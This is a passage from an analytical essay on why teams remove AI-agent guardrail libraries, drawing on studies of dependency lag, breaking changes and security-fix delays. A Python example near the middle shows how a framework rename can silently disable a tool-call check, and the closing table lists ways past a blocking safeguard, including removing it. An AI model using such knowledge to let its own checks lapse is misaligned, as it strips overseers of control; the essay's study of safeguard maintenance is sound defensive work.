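Removing a safeguard eliminates only the lag caused by the safeguard's own constraints or code. It won't make a team's software any newer if the team follows Debian's packages by choice or hasn't noticed a new version.

Much of the lag seems to come from neglect. Zerouali and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 GitHub projects in which 81.5 per cent kept outdated dependencies. The study also surveyed developers, and 69 per cent were unaware that their dependencies were out of date. Mens and Decan describe similar behaviour in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for software projects. Most workflows there used reusable components at least seven months behind the latest version, although their owners had had at least nine months to update. Panter and Eisty report that nearly 70 per cent of popular Docker images that build on another image used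 an outdated version of it, with a median lag of 5.6 months.

Some of that delay may have been deliberate. Developers sometimes move a dependency back to an older version, though Stringer and colleagues found this in at most one in 300 releases of projects with pinned dependencies. They found a reason for 66 of these downgrades, 14 of which were made because of compatibility problems. A team may also wait a few weeks before installing anything new, in case an attacker has tampered with it. Panter and Eisty want measures of lag to distinguish this protective delay from neglect, which current measures don't do.

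LLM Guard's maintainers neglected to keep its limit on Python versions up to date, which constrained any team that wanted Python 3.13. The team's view is what matters to the argument, because the team decides whether to keep the safeguard. Ordinary lag figures can miss this kind of block. A team that runs the last release of LLM Guard has no lag on LLM Guard itself, even as its Python version gets older.

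### The lag that a safeguard imposes

Imposed lag is the technical lag a host has with a safeguard installed, minus the lag it would have without it:

*imposed lag(t)* = *lag with safeguard(t)* − *lag without safeguard(t)*

The lag a safeguard adds is best calculated separately for each dependency, because the maximum lag across all dependencies can hide it. Suppose a safeguard holds a host's framework back by six weeks while the host's database library is a year behind for unrelated reasons. The maximum lag is a year with or without the safeguard, so subtracting one from the other wrongly gives zero.

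If a safeguard supports a new framework version 42 days after its release, roughly the delay at NeMo Guardrails, a team that would otherwise upgrade on release day has to wait six weeks. Its lag grows by a day each day, reaches 41 days on day 41, and returns to zero when the team upgrades on day 42.

A team that always runs a year behind would install the same version on day 365, more than ten months after the safeguard began supporting it. The team would upgrade that day with or without the safeguard, so the imposed lag is zero throughout.

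In general, if a team would adopt a version *h* days after its release and the safeguard supports it after *s* days, the safeguard adds this much to the wait:

*extra wait* = max(0, *s* − *h*)

The six-week safeguard would delay an upgrade by 28 days for a team that already waits two weeks to see whether a release is safe. The formula assumes that a team upgrades as soon as it can. The delay may be longer for a team that upgrades only on fixed dates. If those dates fall on days 30 and 120, a safeguard that is ready on day 42 delays the upgrade by 90 days.

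The zero for the slow team is the main objection to building on premise 1. Software falls behind its dependencies, but if most hosts are already behind, a late safeguard seldom blocks an upgrade they were about to install. The npm data give this objection some support. From 2015, the median lag among lagging releases was between 93 and 192 days, depending on the month, so most of them were already further behind than a six-week delay would have put them. The many downloads of outdated LLM Guard versions hint that some users of guardrail libraries are also slow to upgrade.

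The objection is weaker against safeguards that take much longer than six weeks. A team that adopts each Python version a year late would have wanted Python 3.13 in October 2025. If it was still using the original LLM Guard in early December 2026, it had waited about 14 months longer than it wanted to. When a safeguard's maintainers stop work, *s* has no upper limit, and even very slow teams are eventually blocked. Panter and Eisty add that catching up takes more work the longer a team is delayed, because a larger jump means more code to change and test.

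Frequent incompatible releases also make a moderate delay much worse for teams that upgrade promptly. If a framework releases an incompatible version every *p* days and the safeguard takes *s* days to support each one, a prompt team is behind for a fraction *s*/*p* of the time, as long as *s* is less than *p*. With four such versions a year and six weeks to support each, the team is behind for 168 days a year, or 46 per cent of the time. If they come every six weeks or more often, the team is never current.

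A slow team can also need a particular version immediately, because it fixes a security hole or supports a model the team wants to use. For that upgrade, *h* falls to nearly zero, and the team waits as long as a team that always upgrades on release day.

We don't know how many agent teams upgrade promptly. The newest of these registry-wide datasets ends in 2023, two years before LangChain 1.0, and the people who asked NeMo Guardrails to support that version were the ones who wanted it early. Premise 1 is well supported for software in general, but for safeguards it creates pressure mainly on teams that upgrade within weeks and on anyone whose safeguard has stopped keeping up with its dependencies.

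## How often upgrades break dependent software

The argument's second premise is that new versions of a dependency often break code written for the old ones. If they never did, a team could ignore a safeguard's upper bound and upgrade anyway, so falling behind would matter little. Researchers have measured breakage thoroughly for npm and Maven, but much less for Python, the language of all three guardrail libraries described earlier. Their studies cover ordinary packages, so the rates apply to safeguards only by analogy.

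### Failures that show and failures that don't

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies and divides breaking changes into syntactic and behavioural ones. A syntactic change removes or alters something that other code refers to by name, such as a function or one of its parameters. Python code that uses the old name usually crashes when it reaches that line. A behavioural change keeps the names but alters what the function does, and may cause no error.

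One of their examples comes from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, whose developers changed the default value of one setting between versions 0.21 and 0.22. The accuracy of a short program that relied on the default went from 5 per cent to 82 per cent, and nothing in its output showed that the upgrade was the cause. The change happened to help that program, but a similar change could just as easily worsen a safeguard that uses a classifier to spot dangerous text.

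For a tool-call check, the worst case is that it stops receiving tool calls. Suppose a framework stores the model's requests in a list named `tool_calls`, and a safeguard reads the list before any tool runs:

```python
def check(response):
    for call in getattr(response, "tool_calls", []):
        if call["name"] in FORBIDDEN:
            raise Blocked(call["name"])
```

The `getattr` line fetches the list, or an empty one if the response has none, which is sensible because many responses contain no tool call. In the framework's next version, the developers rename the list `actions`. The safeguard still runs on every response, but it now loops over an empty list and lets every tool call through. If its author had written `response.tool_calls` instead, the first response after the upgrade would have crashed the agent, and the team would have noticed the problem that day.

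A working tool-call check and a broken one produce the same output until the agent tries something forbidden. To tell them apart, a developer has to send a forbidden call through the upgraded framework and confirm that the check blocks it. The agent is unlikely to help detect a broken check. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan injected faults into agents' tools and found that the agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

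Silent changes are common, at least in npm. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,519 changes that developers had labelled as breaking in the histories of 381 popular projects. About 68 per cent were behavioural. Regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, missed 19 per cent of the changes. The sample leaves out any breaking changes that developers made without noticing.

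Tests also miss changes because they exercise only part of the code. Chen and colleagues cite a Java study in which projects' tests covered 58 per cent of calls to direct dependencies and 21 per cent of calls to indirect ones. Behavioural changes are harder to detect automatically than syntactic ones, but researchers have studied them less. Of the 21 papers in the review that classify changes by kind, 18 examine syntactic changes and only 9 examine behavioural ones.

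### Breaks from updates that should have been safe

npm's default version constraint accepts new minor and patch releases, which under semantic versioning shouldn't break anything. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2021), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, tested how well this works. They took a random sample of 384 npm packages that had automated tests. For each release in which a dependency had changed, they installed the versions that npm would have chosen on the release date and ran the package's own tests. Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed, and they went through the failures by hand to find the cause.

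Changes in dependencies broke 450 releases (13.9 per cent) from 45 packages (11.7 per cent of the sample). Most of the other failures came from the packages' own bugs or from outside services that no longer existed.

The 450 failures came from 64 cases in which a dependency broke a package. Minor releases caused 28 of these cases and patch releases another 28, so each type accounts for about 44 per cent and the two together for 87.5 per cent. (Later papers, including the one by Kong and colleagues, give 44 per cent as the combined share.) The study looked for breaks in minor and patch updates, and the three major releases among the 64 cases entered only through indirect dependencies, so these figures don't show that minor releases are riskier than major ones.

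Indirect dependencies caused 37 of the 64 cases, or 57.8 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, the developers of a testing package, ember-cli-qunit, changed the type of object that a function returned in November 2015. The change broke nothing until almost three years later, when another package, broccoli-plugin, released a bug fix that checked its inputs more strictly and rejected that type. A third package, ember-cli-chartjs, then stopped installing, although nobody had changed its code. A safeguard can break in the same way even if neither its maintainers nor the framework's have changed anything.

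### Breaking releases and broken clients

A release can contain a breaking change without breaking many of the projects that use it, called its clients. In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) measured both breaking changes and their effect on clients for Java libraries in Maven's central repository. They compared the compiled code of 119,879 pairs of consecutive releases and listed everything removed or changed incompatibly. They then checked whether clients in large random samples used the affected parts.

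| Type of new release | Releases with a breaking change | Clients that would break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| Minor | 37.9% | 7.8% |
| Major | 61.8% | 11.7% |
| Any release below 1.0 | 26.7% | 16.8% |
| All | 22.0% | 7.9% |

Overall, 20.1 per cent of minor and patch releases broke the rules of semantic versioning. The share fell from 67.7 per cent in 2005 to 16.0 per cent in 2018. Few clients broke, because most didn't use the parts that changed.

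Releases below 1.0 broke clients more often than any other kind of release, including major ones. This matters for agents because many agent frameworks are young. It also supports the caution of a safeguard's maintainer who might cap the allowed version of a 0.x framework, though five in six clients would still have worked with the next release.

An upgrade that only adds to a framework can still break code that the framework calls, which includes many safeguards. Ochoa and colleagues describe a Java web library that added one method to an interface, a list of methods that other code must provide if it implements the interface. A class in Spring's testing framework implemented the interface but lacked the new method, so it was no longer compatible.

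Jayasuriya and colleagues also studied Maven, to see what happens when a client upgrades an outdated dependency. They examined more than 142,000 dependencies, according to Mens and Decan. Upgrading to the latest version broke the client in 11.6 per cent of cases. Upgrading only to the next version broke it in 4.35 per cent, as Chen and colleagues report. For clients that used a library's internal functions, which its developers hadn't meant others to use, the figure was 20.6 per cent.

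Indirect dependencies caused about a fifth of the breaks in Maven, a far smaller share than in npm. Chen and colleagues write at one point that indirect dependencies cause most breaks in both, but their table gives the lower figure for Maven. A team using a JavaScript safeguard may therefore have more trouble finding the cause of a break than a team using a Java one.

### Python, and why the percentages differ

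Comparable figures for PyPI are scarce. The closest comes from the test by Lei and colleagues described earlier, in which 19 per cent of the upgrades that installed without an error then crashed. That is higher than either Maven rate, but the sample was small and can count one bad release several times.

Chen and colleagues report that removals made up 96 per cent of the breaking changes found in Python libraries such as Django and TensorFlow. They also cite Montandon and colleagues, who found 93 breaking changes to default values in three data-science libraries. About 35 per cent of client programs using scikit-learn and 21 per cent of those using pandas, a data-analysis library, were vulnerable to such changes.

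It seems odd that removals should dominate in Python when two-thirds of npm's breaking changes are behavioural. Much of the contrast probably comes from the method. A tool that compares two versions' lists of functions will find every removal and hardly any changes in behaviour, whereas Kong and colleagues started from what developers wrote about their own changes. The headline rates differ for similar reasons:

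| Study | What it counted | How it detected a break | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venturini and colleagues, npm | Packages that broke at least once | Package's own tests | 11.7% |
| Ochoa and colleagues, Maven | Minor and patch releases with a breaking change | Comparing compiled code | 20.1% |
| Ochoa and colleagues, Maven | Clients that would break at the next release | Comparing compiled code | 7.9% |
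| Jayasuriya and colleagues, Maven | Upgrades to the latest version | Compiling the client | 11.6% |
| Jayasuriya and colleagues, Maven | Upgrades to the next version | Compiling the client | 4.35% |
| Jayasuriya and colleagues, Maven (second study) | Upgrades | Client's own tests | 2.3% |
| Lei and colleagues, PyPI | Upgrades that installed without an error | Running one script | 19% |

The 11.7 per cent for npm and the 11.6 per cent for Maven measure different things. The npm figure is the share of packages that broke at least once in their tested history, however many updates they went through. The Maven figure is the share of individual upgrades that failed, so only it can be used as the risk of an upgrade.

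Compiling a client reveals missing functions but not changes in behaviour. Running its tests can reveal both, but only where a test uses the affected code, so the 2.3 per cent figure is better read as a minimum.

The choice of method can reverse a conclusion even on the same data. An earlier study of Maven by Raemaekers and colleagues found breaking changes in 35.9 per cent of major releases and 35.7 per cent of minor ones, which suggested that version numbers were no guide to breakage. Ochoa and colleagues re-analysed that collection with a more accurate tool, leaving out packages that no other project used, and found breaking changes in 72.7 per cent of major releases and 50.1 per cent of minor ones.

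For a team deciding whether to upgrade under an existing safeguard, the relevant rates are per upgrade or per client, about 2 to 19 per cent. Most single upgrades don't break anything that these methods can detect, so "often" in premise 2 is too strong for one upgrade of an ordinary package.

### Why compatible version numbers don't guarantee compatibility

Semantic versioning relies on maintainers to judge whether a change will break other people's code. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) points out that the convention never formally defines backward compatibility and that npm generally doesn't enforce it. The judgement is also hard to make correctly, and in a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, Java developers answered only about 60 per cent of questions about compatibility correctly.

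Many breaking changes are deliberate. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 59 breaking changes in Java libraries, in which developers made 53 per cent to simplify the library or make it easier to maintain, and 32 per cent to add features. Developers may therefore keep breaking safeguards as they simplify a framework, even after it has all the features its users want.

Communities differ in how much breakage they accept. According to Mens and Decan, Bogart and colleagues compared 18 software ecosystems and found that all valued stability and compatibility but had different policies and tools for handling change. Kong and colleagues, citing the same research, describe npm as highly tolerant of breaking changes. That tolerance is hard on developers. Pinckney and colleagues report that the developers Bogart's team interviewed about npm and about CRAN, the package registry for the statistical language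 R, generally found managing dependencies exhausting.

These norms affect who does the work when something changes. Debian's maintainers do much of it themselves by backporting fixes to old versions. An npm maintainer can publish a new major version and leave every dependent project to adapt. Agent frameworks work more like npm in this respect, even when written in Python, as NeMo Guardrails' developers found with LangChain 1.0.

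### How the risk accumulates

A small risk per upgrade adds up over many upgrades. If each one breaks something with probability *p*, and the upgrades are independent of each other, the chance that all *k* of them go smoothly is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one break is therefore:

*P*(at least one break) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the 11.6 per cent rate from Maven, the chance that at least one of ten upgrades breaks the client is 71 per cent, assuming the upgrades are independent. But the 11.6 per cent rate applies to a client that jumps to the latest version, often skipping several releases. For a team that takes every release in turn, the rate for moving to the next version is 4.35 per cent, and the chance over ten upgrades is 36 per cent.

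| Risk per upgrade | 5 upgrades | 10 upgrades | 20 upgrades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.35% (next version, Maven) | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 11.6% (latest version, Maven) | 46% | 71% | 92% |
| 16.8% (next version below 1.0, Maven) | 60% | 84% | 97% |

Ten upgrades could be ten successive releases of one framework or one release each of ten libraries, so a safeguard with many dependencies can go through many upgrades in one afternoon.

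But breaks are probably not independent, because some libraries are much more stable than others. Suppose half of all libraries never break their clients and the other half do so in 8.7 per cent of upgrades. The average is still 4.35 per cent. Over ten upgrades, a client of a stable library has no risk of a break and a client of an unstable one has a 60 per cent risk. The average risk is then 30 per cent, not the 36 per cent the formula gives. The formula therefore overstates how many teams will have a break and understates the risk for teams that depend on an unstable library.

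Breaks also come in clusters. One redesign can move dozens of functions, so a team that upgrades a framework along with its add-on packages may have five failures with one cause. Jayasuriya's two rates allow a rough check of the formula, under which a risk of 4.35 per cent per release would reach 11.6 per cent after about 2.8 releases. If the average jump to the latest version spanned more than 2.8 releases, breaks accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts.

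### Agent frameworks

Agent software is likely to break more often than older software. *LogicHunter* (2026) describes agent frameworks as having conventional kinds of bugs but fast-changing interfaces, with frequent breaking changes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) finds that LangChain upgrades often break existing code and that the framework has version conflicts with pydantic. It also reports that AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, changed the format of its tool definitions between versions 0.2 and 0.4. A safeguard that reads tool definitions to decide what an agent may do would have had to change too.

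LangChain's interfaces were unstable well before version 1.0. *What a diff makes* (2025) tests automatic code migration by moving a small application from LangChain 0.0.169 to 0.3.14. Between those versions, LangChain grew from one library into a collection of packages, which changed how applications import its tools and call language models. *SelfHeal* (2026) finds that the most common fixes developers make to LangChain agents are changing versions and updating outdated references. In agents built without a framework, most fixes concern how the code reads data, such as the model's responses.

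*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,268 bug reports and code samples from people building agents. Conflicting or missing dependencies caused 14 per cent of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 13 per cent of those on GitHub. A broader category, which also includes faults in the libraries themselves, made up 17 to 19 per cent. The corresponding share in software built on PyTorch was 16 per cent, so on this evidence agents are no worse than other machine-learning programs.

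In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and SmolAgents. Faults in dependencies or the surrounding environment caused 11.5 per cent of them. Import errors made up 7.3 per cent, about twice the 3.5 per cent in an earlier study of LangChain and two other frameworks. This is some evidence that the problem is getting worse, but the two studies covered different sets of frameworks and classified import errors differently.

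Neither study shows how often an upgrade breaks an agent, because both report shares of bugs. If breaking changes and every other kind of bug in a framework doubled, breaking changes would make up the same share of bugs, but users would have twice as many breaks.

Some of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues found would disable a safeguard without raising an error. In 46 cases, or 11 per cent, the framework ran steps in the wrong order or skipped them, ignored a user's settings, or kept an incomplete record. One AutoGen bug left the list of available tools out of the log of each model call, so a reviewer couldn't have seen what the agent was able to do. Upgrades didn't necessarily cause these bugs, but a new release can introduce similar ones. When developers fixed bugs in the layer that includes monitoring, they added a test only 31 per cent of the time.

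Islam and colleagues classed 1.6 per cent of the Stack Overflow bugs and 5.6 per cent of the GitHub bugs as silent failures. These are probably underestimates, since people can report only the failures they notice.

None of these studies measures how often upgrading an agent framework breaks dependent software, including the safeguards attached to it, or what share of those breaks are silent. The pace of releases may matter more than the exact break rate. LlamaIndex, another popular framework, released more than 140 versions in 2024, according to Islam and colleagues. If each version had a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a given safeguard, independently of the rest, a team that installed them all would have had about an even chance of at least one break that year. The lowest rate per upgrade in the older studies is more than four times that 0.5 per cent. Premise 2 is therefore weak for a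 single upgrade but fairly strong for a team that keeps up with a fast-moving framework for a year.

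## When security fixes force an upgrade

A team can run an old framework for years if nothing makes upgrading urgent. The argument's third premise is that upgrading sometimes becomes urgent, and the team then cannot wait for its safeguard to work with the new version. The team may need a feature in the new version, the old version may be about to lose support, or somebody may have found a security hole in the old version.

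Much of the demand for upgrades in the guardrail cases came from features. TruLens set aside its NeMo adapter to support LangChain 1.x, a change unrelated to security. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, German and colleagues, 2017), one surveyed developer admitted giving security issues lower priority than the features customers had ordered.

Teams get more warning when support for a Python version is going to end. Python's developers publish security fixes for each version for about five years, so Python 3.12, the newest version that LLM Guard accepts, should get them until October 2028. A team worried only about security flaws in Python itself can keep LLM Guard until then.

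Vulnerabilities arrive without notice, and researchers have measured how projects respond to them. The researchers studied ordinary packages and applications, so their results apply to safeguards only by analogy.

### From a fix to running software

A fix reaches users in stages. The package's maintainers publish it in a release, projects that depend directly on the package adopt that release, and projects that depend on those projects follow. Finally, someone rebuilds and restarts the application. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues, 2019) measured the first three stages using vulnerability reports up to August 2020.

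Just releasing a fix can take months. The developers of socket.io, a network communication library, merged a fix on 27 April 2012 and published it 89 days later. In a sample of 231 fixes, the median fix changed 10 lines of code, but the median release containing one changed 219. A team that wants the fix also has to take the release's other changes, including any breaking ones.

The next stages are slower. This table gives the median number of days that each step took, depending on whether the dependents took the fix from the package's newest branch or from an older one:

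| Step | Newest branch | Older branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To direct dependents | 164 | 89 |
| To their dependents | 157 | 139 |
| One level further | 130 | 101 |
| Each later level | 112 | 96 |

Delays accumulate at each level. Adding the medians gives a rough estimate of 451 days for a fix on the newest branch to pass through three levels. A safeguard can be one of those levels. If it depends on the vulnerable library and caps the library's version, the team has to wait for a new release of the safeguard as well as for the fix.

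High-severity fixes reached direct dependents in a median of 91 days, compared with 194 days for medium severity and 123 for low severity. Fixes therefore don't consistently spread faster as severity rises.

Registry data don't show the last stage, deployment. An application with a lock file or a prebuilt Docker image keeps running the old version until someone updates it, even if every package in the chain has adopted the fix.

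Most vulnerabilities are also old by the time anyone reports them. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that half of the vulnerabilities in the packages behind 52 open-source language models went undiscovered for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in earlier work on PyPI by Alfadel and colleagues. In the median package with any reported vulnerability, the reports covered 87.5 per cent of its versions. A safeguard that pins a library to a version with no reported vulnerabilities may well be keeping in place a vulnerability that someone will report in three years' time.

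### How quickly projects respond

A fix is usually available before a vulnerability is made public. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found this for 83.1 per cent of npm vulnerabilities, with the median fix released 19 days before publication. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share in Maven, about 82 per cent. In the remaining Maven cases, users waited from a few days to more than four months for a fixed version.

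Projects then took their time. Hasan and colleagues traced 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fixed release:

- The median delay after the release was 85.6 days.
- A third of the adoptions came within 30 days, and about half took more than 90.
- 85.3 per cent came after the vulnerability was public.

Few of these projects seem to have updated because of the vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues linked to the adoptions, and only 7 per cent mentioned it. Most of the others were routine updates that happened to include the fix. The dataset contains 44,450 pairings of a vulnerability with an exposed project, and the 1,677 cases are less than 4 per cent of them. Many of the rest may never have updated, in which case the true pace is even slower.

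Rahman and colleagues also calculated post-fix exposure time. It works like their time-out-of-date measure but counts only the days when a package's latest release would install a vulnerable version of a dependency even though a fixed version exists. The mean was 366 days for Cargo, 436 for PyPI and 962 for npm. These means exclude packages with no exposure, so they describe the affected minority (4,930 packages on PyPI), not the typical package.

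Some developers don't know that a library they use is vulnerable. The often-repeated figure that 69 per cent are unaware comes from a survey by Kula and colleagues. They took five vulnerabilities in Java libraries and found 120 projects that had not responded to them. They could contact 64 of these, and 16 replied. Eleven of the 16 developers had been unaware of the vulnerability. The sample excluded developers who had already fixed the problem, so the share among all developers could be much lower. Eleven of the projects updated after the enquiry, which suggests that a notification can create pressure to update where there was none. All 16 developers named the effort of migrating as a reason for not updating.

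Their other well-known figure, 81.5 per cent of projects with outdated dependencies, is really an average over library versions. On average, 81.5 per cent of the systems that used a version at its peak were still using it when the study ended.

This slowness weakens premise 3. As with ordinary upgrades, a safeguard that catches up in 40 days doesn't delay a team that takes 86 days to upgrade, and a team that never hears of the vulnerability has no reason to remove the safeguard. But a block as long as the one at NeMo Guardrails would have delayed the one-third of adopters who upgraded within 30 days.

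Language-model projects show a similar split. Only 17.3 per cent of the projects that Liu and colleagues studied had merged a change to address a vulnerability. When maintainers updated a package for this reason, half of the updates came within 11 days of the first safe release. Among projects that listed their dependencies in a file, 75.8 per cent included at least one vulnerable version.

So the premise holds for the minority of teams that follow advisories and act on them within weeks. Nobody has measured the overlap, but these are probably also the teams most likely to have installed a safeguard. If so, the averages understate how much the premise matters for safeguards.

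### Fixes outside a safeguard's version range

A safeguard blocks a fix only if the fix comes in a version that the safeguard excludes. In the sample of 231 npm fixes that Chinthanet and colleagues examined, 64.5 per cent came in patch releases, 28.1 per cent in minor releases and 7.4 per cent in major ones. If a safeguard's dependencies behave in the same way, its constraint determines the share of fixes that it excludes. The risk adds up over several fixes just as the risk of breakage does over several upgrades. For five independent fixes, roughly what a host might see in a year, the results are:

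| Safeguard's constraint | Fixes it excludes | Chance of excluding at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the next major version | 7.4% | 32% |
| Below the next minor version | 35.5% | 89% |
| Pin | 100% | 100% |

The number five is only an example. The middle row matters most for young frameworks, because cautious maintainers cap 0.x packages at the next minor version.

These percentages apply to a host that is already up to date within its series, and many hosts aren't. Among direct dependents that upgraded to get a fix published as a patch release, only 26 per cent moved up by a patch version, while 46 per cent moved up by a minor version and 28 per cent by a major one. Some may have chosen the newest version when a smaller step would have done, but others had presumably fallen too far behind for a smaller step to be available. A safeguard that has already delayed upgrades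 can therefore make an otherwise easy security fix hard to apply.

Some projects ignore a security fix that requires a large upgrade. In one of the Java cases that Kula and colleagues followed, a compatible update fixed a vulnerability in the library commons-beanutils, and use of the vulnerable version fell from 19 systems to 11 within nine months. In another, the replacement for the vulnerable commons-httpclient was a redesigned library, and use of the old version rose from 165 systems to 209 after the advisory.

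Other projects remove the vulnerable package. When the fix came in a major release, 53.6 per cent of the direct dependents in Chinthanet and colleagues' data removed the package instead of upgrading it, compared with just under 20 per cent for minor and patch releases. This difference is the best evidence here that security upgrades requiring a lot of work lead to removal. However, the percentages cover only projects that either upgraded or removed the package, and some may have removed it for unrelated reasons. These projects also removed the vulnerable package itself, whereas a team with a blocking safeguard would remove a different package to make way for the fix.

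Mahon and colleagues found that only 1.2 per cent of packages on PyPI had constraints that shut out every safe version. Another 141,044 packages, or 37 per cent, had constraints that accepted both vulnerable and safe versions. Those constraints allow an upgrade but don't prompt one, because pip leaves a vulnerable version in place if it is already installed and satisfies the constraint.

The forced cases can be hard to find. On average, the vulnerable package was 4.1 levels down the dependency chain. About two-fifths of the affected packages were stuck on an old version of one library, urllib3, which handles web requests. The Guardrails AI cap on LiteLLM was much easier to spot because it applied to a direct dependency.

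### Backports and the transformers flaw

A backport avoids the conflict by bringing the fix to a version that the safeguard already accepts. Suppose a safeguard requires a library to be below version 2.0, but the fix is in 2.0. If Debian backports the fix to the 1.4 that it ships, the safeguard still installs and the host is no longer vulnerable.

The team still has to wait, but for Debian's maintainers rather than the safeguard's. Debian also promises support only for the software it ships, so its maintainers won't patch an agent framework that a team installs from PyPI.

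In Chinthanet and colleagues' npm data, 13.5 per cent of the 21,324 direct dependents that adopted a fix took it from a backport to an older branch. Those dependents took a median of 89 days to adopt the fix, against 164 for the others, as one would expect if they had less code to change. But when the researchers compared fixes of equal severity, the effect of the branch was small or negligible. The researchers recommend that maintainers publish security fixes in emergency patch releases with no new features, which would also help users of capped versions.

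A recent flaw in transformers, the model library that LLM Guard pinned, shows what happens without a backport. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a mistake in Trainer, the library's class for training models. Trainer can resume a run from a checkpoint, a set of files saved during training, one of which holds the state of the random number generator. Trainer loads that file with a PyTorch function that can run code hidden in a file, without restricting the function to plain data. An attacker who gets someone to load a doctored checkpoint can therefore run any code on that person's machine.

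OSV lists every version 4 release, up to 4.57.6, as affected and gives 5.0.0 as the only fix. The entry dates from 7 April 2026 and still recorded no backport to version 4 when it was last revised on 13 July. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) gives the first fixed version as 5.0.0rc3, a preview release of version 5. A safeguard that requires transformers below 5 therefore excludes the fix.

A team in this position may be able to protect itself by upgrading PyTorch and staying on transformers 4, because the flaw affects only hosts with PyTorch below version 2.6. (Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* offers no mitigation that meets the company's criteria, which include ease of use and stability.) LLM Guard's mid-2024 settings would have blocked that upgrade too, because they capped PyTorch below 2.6.

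The danger to such a team would still have been small. LLM Guard's scanners run finished models and don't need to resume a training run, so they shouldn't reach the faulty line. The databases also rate the flaw's severity differently, with OSV giving it 7.8 out of 10 (high) and GitLab 6.5 (medium), partly because GitLab scores the attack as harder to carry out.

A team that reads the advisory closely could reasonably keep its safeguard and accept the risk. This is harder if an automated scanner flags every affected version and company rules require someone to clear the flags. The upgrade then becomes urgent whether or not an attacker could exploit the flaw.

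### When waiting is safer

Upgrading quickly also carries a risk. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI. According to the security company Rapid7, researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 were safe, so only people who installed 0.10.1 that day were at risk. Rapid7 advised them to replace any passwords and access keys that the code could have reached. The maintainers found no sign that data had left through their own systems, but it could have been stolen by another route.

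A team that waited a day before installing any new release would have been unharmed. Dependabot's cooldown setting, the subject of *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), automates such a wait. How much a wait helps depends on how soon someone spots the attack. Detecting an attack within two hours is quick. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, cite an earlier study in which malicious packages took an average of 209 days to be reported and removed, and few teams would delay every upgrade that long.

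A blocking safeguard also delays upgrades, so one might expect it to give some protection by accident. He and colleagues tested a similar idea, that a project can protect itself by pinning its direct dependencies. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub, and made a copy of each in which every direct dependency had a pin. They then simulated what npm would have installed for both versions at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. The averages per project were:

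| Measure | Original constraints | All direct dependencies pinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency links open to automatic updates | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning raised the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27 per cent and hardly changed the number of links through which a malicious update could arrive. Most of a project's dependencies are indirect, and pinning a direct dependency doesn't freeze the packages it depends on.

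The effect also depends on the number of packages in the project's dependency graph, *N*. In He and colleagues' regression, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of open links by approximately:

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*)

For a project with 150 dependencies, this means roughly a tenth fewer open links. The benefit disappears at 498 dependencies, and for a project with 2,000, pinning increases open links by roughly an eighth. About a quarter of the GitHub projects had more than 498 dependencies. The increase occurs because npm often installs several copies of a package. Pins make it harder for two parts of a project to share one copy, so npm installs more, and some of these bring in further dependencies.

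Python can't install extra copies this way. He and his colleagues expect pinning in Python to reduce the risk of malicious updates slightly but to cause many more version conflicts. They also assume in their simulation that nobody revises a pin during the year, so a team that updates its pins regularly should be less exposed to vulnerabilities than the table implies.

For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lock file, which freezes indirect dependencies too. About 44 per cent of the GitHub projects had one in their repository. With a lock file, a team can wait two weeks after each release before upgrading, but still upgrade within the hour if someone reports a serious security hole. If a safeguard's version cap blocks the upgrade, the team has to override the cap, remove the safeguard, or wait for the safeguard's maintainers to raise the cap.

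## Why teams remove a safeguard or find another way out

A team whose safeguard blocks an upgrade has at least six options. Premise 4 holds that removal is often the cheapest of them.

| Response | Cost to the team | Protection that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for a compatible release | A delayed upgrade, which costs more each month | Full, on the old version |
| Override the version constraint | Minutes, plus testing | Anything from full to none, possibly without an error |
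| Patch or fork the safeguard | Hours to weeks, then upkeep | Full, if the patch is right |
| Run it separately from the agent | Building and running a second service | Full for checks that don't need to run inside the framework |
| Replace it | Choosing, installing and tuning another product | Depends on the new product |
| Remove it | Minutes to hours | None from this safeguard |

A safeguard is easy to remove because the agent still works without it. Once someone removes the package from the dependency list and deletes the few lines of code that call it, the upgrade goes through.

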